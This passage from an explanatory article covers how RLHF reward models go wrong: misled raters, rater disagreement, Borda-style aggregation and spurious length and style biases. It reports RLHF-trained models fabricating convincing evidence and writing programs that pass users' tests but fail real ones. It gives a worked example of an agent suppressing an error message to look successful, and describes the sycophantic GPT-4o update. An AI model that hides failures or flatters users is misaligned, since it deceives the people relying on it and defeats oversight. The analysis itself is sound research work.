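The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, and once with a reward model trained on judgements from people with no time limit. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

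| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed raters | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. With the second reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

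The question-answering models had always invented evidence, but after training their inventions were more convincing, with plausible statistics and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

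When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

### Raters see only part of what happened

Even an unbiased rater with plenty of time can reward the wrong thing if they can't see the evidence. For example, an AI agent installing software might run hundreds of commands while the rater sees only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to such cases.

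Write $s$ for everything that happened, $G(s)$ for its true value and $o$ for what the rater saw. The rater assigns a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each possible course of events and estimates the value as an average. Leaving out a scaling constant, the rater's choices then follow

$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s), \qquad P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\big(\hat{G}(o_1) - \hat{G}(o_2)\big)$$

This rater wants the right things and makes no careless errors. But even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns $\hat{G}$, the value raters infer, instead of $G$.

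An example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose an installation fails, and the agent can either spend an hour fixing the error or suppress the error message and leave the software broken. A quick installation without problems is worth 4 points, one that needed the slow repair is worth 2, and a broken one is worth −1. Raters who see a quick run with no error message think there is an 80% chance that all went well and a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure.

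| What the agent does | What the rater sees | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the error | The error, the repair and the delay | 2 | 2 |
| Hides the error | A quick run with no error message | −1 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3 |

A response that hides the error scores 1 point higher than one that fixes it, so 73% of raters will choose it, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. If raters suspect a hidden failure with probability $p$, hiding the error scores $4 - 5p$, and it remains advantageous until $p$ reaches 40%.

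Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better because it makes raters overestimate its results more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real value to stop raters from underestimating its results. For example, an agent might print a long, unwanted log to prove that it installed a package.

Lang and colleagues consider cases where what happened fully determines what raters see. They prove that if RLHF favours a different policy from the true objective, RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly best one. The same applies to DPO.

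If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved, they could allow for hidden failures, and their estimates would be right on average. Developers could also correct for raters' beliefs if they knew them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases and found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the choices in that case were also consistent with rewards that favour hiding errors. In practice, developers rarely know what raters believe about events they can't see.

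### Users prefer to hear that they were right

Users asking for advice have a personal stake in the answer, which paid raters usually lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, across 11 language models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or illegality.

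The average covers three kinds of prompts, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' approval rate was 48% higher than human advisers'. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and approved of 47% of 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions.

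These differences, which average 49, are probably in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, human advisers approved in 39% of cases and the models' rate was 47% higher. If that also means percentage points, the models approved in about 86% of cases, counting only answers that clearly approved or disapproved.

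The *Science* paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read about an invented conflict and an AI model's response to it, while others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI responses. A single sycophantic interaction made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

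The preprint covers two experiments with 1,604 people. In the live chats, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to make amends. For the invented conflicts, willingness was 28% lower. Yet in both experiments people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises another experiment in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

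The effect depended on what the model told people about their actions, not on its tone. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that delivering the same content more neutrally "made no difference".

Each participant rated a single version instead of choosing between two, so a 9% higher score doesn't measure how often the sycophantic answer would win a comparison. The live chats also covered deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. But the experiments show that users can give higher marks to advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship, and training on those marks would reward such advice.

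### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and had concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

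OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the causes. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the weight of each affects how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Besides adding the new signal, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

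OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more emphasis on feedback, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports retraining the model without the new signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed to the problem. The case also doesn't show that paid raters' comparisons caused the problem. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary signal was, but if that signal relied on such comparisons, they had helped limit sycophancy.

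The tests before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. Those results were a poor check because the training signal had already taught the model to please users.

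### Do experts, instructions and more time help?

Many of the raters in these studies were non-experts working quickly, so better conditions should reduce their mistakes. The comparison by Hosking and colleagues supports this, since careful checking found almost five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the online workers did. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of expertise, time and motivation.

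The workers' instructions told them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but this was not enough. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven types of error. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and properly motivated raters, or combining several people's judgements.

A checklist changes what raters reward. Workers who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely than workers who gave only an overall score. This helps if the checklist covers what matters and raters notice the errors.

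In an experiment on misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, used it to generate 4,096 answers to each prompt, and had different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have picked one about 25% of the time.

Giving raters more time is a less reliable fix. In Wen and colleagues' study, training the reward model on untimed judgements gave no visible protection. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with that model and by 23.5 points with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The untimed raters had judged arguments written by people and GPT-4, not those the policy later learned to write, and the reward model may not have learned everything the raters knew. The people who judged the final answers had only three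 minutes, so raters with more time might have caught more errors.

Careful judgement also takes a lot of time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people determined the correct answer to each question, with no time limit. If each person took 20 minutes, judging one answer to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts this carefully would take 33,000 to 55,000 hours. Even unlimited time would not help a rater catch an error missing from the log they were given, unless developers also gave them access to the system itself.

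## Can one score represent many people?

Even if all raters chose sincerely and consistently and noticed every error, they would still disagree, because people want different things from an answer. A reward model has to turn their conflicting choices into one score per answer, and that score can misrepresent what the group wants.

### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested.

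The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task, where the answers follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
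| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable to help | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

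The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, without asking the raters. When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. A rater who picks the longer answer may want more detail or may just be impressed by length, and some disagreements may come from raters who would not make the same choice twice. The shares are therefore rough, but many of the disagreements have no obvious right answer. For example, raters split over whether a request to "pretend you are a postgresql server" calls for a description of the server or an imitation of one.

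Reward models' scores barely reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. On pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, models trained on majority votes gave their preferred answer an average 75% to 79% chance of winning. The averages were similar on contested pairs.

The researchers also tested whether a small score gap is a sign of a contested pair. By chance, a contested pair would have a smaller gap than an agreed one 50% of the time. With the Bradley-Terry models, this happened 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority vote made little difference (44% and 49%).

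Even a perfectly fitted gap between two answers' scores can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. The gap should be zero if half of the raters love the first answer and half love the second, but also if nobody cares which answer they get.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

With three answers, a single score can reverse a majority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Raters compare each pair equally often and always follow their ranking.

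| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, but the best-fitting scores put B first because B wins every comparison with C and A does not. The gap of 0.31 between their scores implies that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but 60% choose A. More data won't help, because no set of three scores fits all three win rates.

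If C is removed, A scores 0.41 higher than B. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether the comparison includes an answer that hardly anyone would want. It also depends on how often raters compare each pair. With C included, A still comes first if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C.

### The general rule: Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. They call anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They showed that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

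The reason is short. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of raters who choose $a$ over $b$. At the best fit, the predicted wins of each answer must equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

If the left side were smaller, raising $r(a)$ would lower the loss. If we also compare $a$ with itself, we add $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides, and the left side becomes the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher total of wins always gets a higher score.

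Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. There is a case for its result in the example, since B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. If everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0, B is worth 1.4 on average and A is worth 1.2.

But suppose the majority values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the minority's values stay the same. A is now worth 6 on average and B still 1.4, although every rater makes exactly the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Bradley-Terry recovers the order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This is plausible when the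 deviations come from careless mistakes, but not when people have different needs.

Their example is a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. For a minority, that information could determine whether they can afford to go. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to give lower scores to responses that mention the grant.

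Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 60%. Raters who know how developers will use their answers therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Near-duplicates also matter, because extra copies of C would give B more easy wins. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), work from 2025 showed that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can remove this sensitivity.

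### When every rater agrees and the score does not

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, judges a rule by whether it meets basic requirements. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it must score higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores must follow that ranking.

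In the worked example, the scores violate the second requirement because they give the ranking B, A, C, while the majority's ranking is A, B, C. Bradley-Terry does meet the first requirement when scores are unrestricted.

Ge and colleagues study a more restricted model, in which a fixed list of numbers describes each answer and the answer's score is a weighted sum of those numbers. They assume that each rater's ranking also follows from some weighted sum of the same numbers. They prove that Bradley-Terry can then violate both requirements, as can any method that minimises a loss of the same general shape. A reward model can therefore rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. Roughly, this can happen because each weight affects many comparisons at once, so fitting the weights may get one pair wrong in order to match the others better.

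A standard reward model ends in a weighted sum, so the result applies directly if developers train only that last layer. But they usually train the whole network, which can also change the numbers that describe each answer. The theorem shows that violations are possible, but not that they are common.

Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that meets both requirements. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), presents a practical algorithm that violates these requirements less often than Bradley-Terry on synthetic and real data, though it still covers only rewards that are weighted sums.

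### How much value can a single score lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the result can be for the average user. In their model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score is its value to that user times a constant $k$. A larger $k$ means users more reliably pick the answer they value more. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method delivers, in the worst case over all groups of users. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get on average half the value they could have had.

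Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose $k = 5$, and about 9% of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 91% value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The minority almost always chooses its favourite and the majority slightly prefers the alternative, so every comparison splits 50–50. No method can tell from single comparisons that the minority's favourite is worth 0.092 on average and the others only 0.036.

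Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$D = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 for $k = 5$. Without a KL limit, RLHF does worse than $D$ but never worse than $D^2$, which is about 6.4. Perhaps surprisingly, the guarantees weaken as users choose more reliably. Noisy choices carry information about strength of feeling, because people waver more when they care less.

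With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $k$. The proof uses three answers. Most users love the third, like the first slightly and don't value the second at all, while a tiny minority loves only the second. Nearly all comparisons involve the third answer. The first two rarely beat it, but the minority's votes give the second a few more wins than the first, and so a higher score. The starting policy almost never produces the third answer, and the KL limit keeps it rare, so training favors the second answer over the first, even though almost nobody values the second.

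This construction needs comparisons between answers very different from those the starting policy produces. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from its supervised models, so they were closer to what its starting policy produced. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons match the starting policy exactly. Their result is a good reason to collect comparisons between answers the policy is likely to give.

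An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, $D$, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy within the same KL limit, instead of giving each answer a score. With no KL limit, it would choose A in the earlier example. B was worth more to the average user when the values were evenly spaced, but choosing A has a milder worst case.

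### Predicting a range of scores

One way to account for disagreement is to train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, represents this distribution either as an average and a spread or as probabilities for a set of possible scores. A wide spread suggests that people would disagree about how good the answer is.

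They tested this in 2023 on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data gets no information about which standard applied to each pair. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
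|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, using the lowest 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by a point near the bottom of its predicted distribution, not from predicting the distribution alone. Scoring this way penalises answers that do badly by either of the two standards. It also gives a small minority almost a veto, which makes more sense when the question is about safety than when it is about taste.

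Zhang and colleagues later trained distributional models on all raters' choices, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their best models gave contested pairs a higher disagreement score than pairs raters agreed on 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. The MultiPref model predicted raters' choices as well as Bradley-Terry did, while the HelpSteer2 model was about 2 points less accurate. These models detect some disagreement but would still mislabel many pairs.

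### Separate scores for groups and individuals

A developer can also train a separate score for each group of raters. In the worked example, one score would put A first and the other B, so the conflict would be visible. Someone must still decide how to combine the scores when the model gives everybody the same answer. Maximising the average and protecting the worst-off group are both defensible, and they can lead to different answers. Averaging would also give more influence to a group that chooses more consistently, even if it cared no more about the outcome, because gaps between Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably people choose.

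Personal reward models score responses separately for each user. Few people will make thousands of comparisons, so most methods learn a shared structure from many users and then fit a small part of the model to each person. LoRE, for example, learns several basic scoring functions and combines them using different weights for each user.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared such methods with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices. They measured pairwise accuracy for users who were not in the original training data:

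| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | Shared model | Personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries, two simple styles) | 100 | 73.7% | 65.3% to 87.0% |
| PRISM (conversations with chatbots) | 14.5 | 64.5% | 49.1% to 62.7% |
| Pref-LaMP (titles of research papers) | 49 | 85.0% | 43.6% to 85.0% |

Personal models clearly beat the shared model only on TLDR, where users' tastes differ in a simple way and each user supplied plenty of data. For PRISM, the table gives results for the full test set. The paper's main text reports a larger lead for the shared model, 77.9% against at most 74.3%, but on a test with only one comparison per user.

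The researchers built Pref-LaMP to check whether better scores lead to better writing. Each task is to write a paper's title from its abstract, and the result is compared with the author's real title. They used each reward model to steer a language model's choice of words as it wrote, without retraining it. LoRE had a pairwise accuracy of 65.6% and the shared model 85.0%, but with a 7-billion-parameter language model, both produced titles with the same word overlap with the real ones (46.0 on a scale of 100). Unsteered titles scored 45.5. Simply putting some of the user's earlier choices in the prompt, selected for their similarity to the new task, raised the overlap to 48.9.

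The rejected titles belonged to other papers on similar topics, so a reward model could often identify the right one without any information about the author's taste, which favours the shared model. Steering also requires scores for unfinished text, which many reward models handle badly. Rezk and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Their results support trying examples in the prompt first more strongly than they support giving up on personal rewards.

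*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models' scores reflect what a particular person wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with written criteria for what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the criteria and one that avoided them.

Without any information about the user, the best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. It may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. With the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, so the main difficulty was working out what the user wanted.

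Adding information about users' past questions directly to the input made general reward models less accurate, because they had not learned to use it. Using a separate model to first turn this history into likely criteria recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above its original level. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation reached at most 71% accuracy even with a user profile, which was below the best general model. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so methods designed to learn from repeated choices could not work as intended.

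The benchmark partly measures general helpfulness as well as personal taste. Human checkers rated the preferred answers 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for general helpfulness on a five-point scale. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice, which helps explain why models did so much better than chance without knowing the user.

### The case for one score

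Many comparisons are not contested, including 61% of the pairs in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2 by Zhang and colleagues' definition. For those pairs, a shared score draws on everyone's choices, while a personal score has to be fitted to the same preferences from only a handful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *P-GenRM* that existing personal reward models struggle with new users who have given little feedback.

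A deployed model also needs a default for answering people it knows nothing about and for handling ambiguous prompts. Personal scores help only once the model knows the user, and they carry their own risks. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one person's past feedback may amplify that person's extreme preferences, and suggests combining it with a shared safety model.

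A single reward model may be able to handle much of the conflict between people's preferences if the prompt includes the relevant context. If users say they want two sentences, or the language model first asks what kind of help they want, the reward model can score a short answer highly for one person and a long one highly for another. This could resolve many disagreements about length, format and underspecified tasks. Refusals are harder, because a user's own preference cannot settle whether the language model should help with something that might hurt other people.

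## What does a reward model learn instead of quality?

A reward model can also go wrong when everyone agrees which answer is better. Its training data record which answer won but not why, so the model learns whatever helps it predict the winner, which can include spurious features such as length.

### How length gets into the score

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and care only about completeness. They pick the more complete answer 80% of the time and misjudge the rest. Longer answers are usually more complete, but not always:

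| | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more complete | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Shorter answer is more complete | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The longer answer wins 65% of the time, although no rater cares about length. A reward model that measured only length would learn to score the longer answer 0.62 higher, which would lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0.65. One that measured completeness perfectly would lower it to 0.50. Also measuring length would not lower the loss further, because the more complete answer wins 80% of the time whether it is longer or shorter.

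The loss therefore favours the real cause, completeness, if the network can detect it. But completeness is harder to judge than length. Suppose the network can tell which answer is more complete only 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. Length is then the better clue, since the longer answer is more complete 75% of the time. Even when the network judges the shorter answer to be more complete, raters choose the longer one 54% of the time, so the best-fitting scores rank the longer one higher. This reward model ranks the longer answer higher in all 100 pairs, although raters chose it in only 65.

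If the data lacked the 25 pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete, length and completeness would predict the same winners. Scoring answers by either one would give the same loss, so the network might learn length, completeness or a mixture of the two.

A bias like this can have three causes. If people also choose the longer answer when only length differs, the reward model learned the bias from its raters. If they don't, but the preferred answers in the training data tended to be longer for other reasons, as in the example, the cause is the composition of the dataset. If reward models trained on identical data still differ consistently, the likely cause is the base model, the language model from which each one was trained.

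### Length in real preference data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. The choices in Stack are inferred from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. For RLCD, a language model writes one answer under instructions to be helpful and another under instructions to be unhelpful, and the first counts as preferred without any human rating.

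The researchers then generated sets of eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between score and length. A correlation of 1 means that scores rise in a straight line with length, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
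| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Longer answers are preferred only slightly more often in the data, yet the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. WebGPT has the weakest preference for long answers but the strongest correlation between score and length. Its reward model was also the least accurate, which fits the worked example, where the network relied on length because it could barely detect quality. However, three datasets are too few to establish this pattern.

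The researchers balanced the data by removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward but left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing, so it had learned little besides length. Discarding data may also have lowered its accuracy. On RLCD, which used no human raters, the correlation remained after balancing, so raters can't have caused it.

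Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual comparisons during training. For most of them, the reward model kept giving the two answers nearly equal scores, which means that it had learned little about those comparisons. When its predictions were confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and it did so in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes.

In a further test, they replaced the learned reward with a simple formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred answers from the policy trained with this formula to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the learned reward. The judges may have favoured longer answers themselves, but the formula-trained policy came close with answers about half as long, averaging 118 tokens against 230.

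### Do people share these biases?

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between reward and length isn't always a fault. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the spurious part. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the results to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the influence of other changes that rewriting causes.

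They tested 100 pairs for each of five features and took the majority choice of three people on each pair. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All had been trained on Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many leading open reward models.

The reward models scored versions with lists or similar structure higher 89.5% of the time, and people favored structure about as much. The models seem to have learned this preference from raters. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer was structured, raters preferred it 65.5% of the time.

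By contrast, an answer with jargon beat one without it only 54.4% of the time in the same sample, yet the reward models developed a strong preference for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. People also liked jargon less in these pairs than the training data suggested. Answers with jargon had probably won some of the original comparisons because of their other features, so this bias seems to come from the dataset's composition.

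Reward models and people also disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing vague answers, which make many broad claims and few specific ones. But the reward models chose flattering versions slightly less often than people did.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement may come from people who were nearly indifferent between versions that differed only in style. The direction of the preferences is more informative, because people slightly disliked the exaggerated features that a reward model favoured. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

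These reward models still favour length, but they chose the more verbose version only about 60% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 2023 correlations, which come from answers that differed in content as well as length. It also comes from open models trained on data from 2024, and the private reward models behind commercial chatbots may treat length differently.

### When style competes with correctness

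*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models still prefer a right answer when a wrong one looks better. It covers chat, mathematics, programming and safety, and most of its wrong answers contain subtle errors. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

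The table shows pairwise accuracy for four of the nearly 40 models tested:

| Model | Right answer has the more elaborate style | Both have the same style | Wrong answer has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

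If style had no effect, the three figures in each row would be the same. The Skywork model has the best overall average, yet its accuracy is 42 points lower when the wrong answer has the elaborate style than when the right answer does. SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, has the opposite bias and is more accurate when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

The paper's abstract describes 46.6% as the average for the best reward models, but it is the Skywork model's result alone. The top 20 models average 46.0%.

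A factual error can have little effect on a reward model's score. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop from the error.

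Style affects a reward model's scores most where correctness is hardest to detect. When the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one, the Skywork model scored the right answer higher only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. Scoring correctness separately doesn't help much if the model can't detect errors. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but in these two subjects its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

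### When only the wording changes

A reliable reward model should rank two answers the same way when their wording changes but their meaning doesn't. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways meant not to change which answer is better. Some imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, while others are deliberately odd, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text.

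They tested ten leading reward models from the RewardBench ranking, and all of them became less accurate. Some alterations pushed accuracy below 50%. The researchers also trained a reward model of their own in the standard way, with these results:

| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alterations | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
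| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

On difficult chat pairs, the alterations removed about four fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Much of the overall loss comes from changes that few users would make. The paraphrasing results are more relevant to normal use, and they may understate how often rankings change. Accuracy shows only the net effect, so a ranking that a paraphrase corrects cancels out one that it makes wrong. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning.

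In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading, so a reward model could pick the correct solution by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, which means part of its original accuracy had come from the format.

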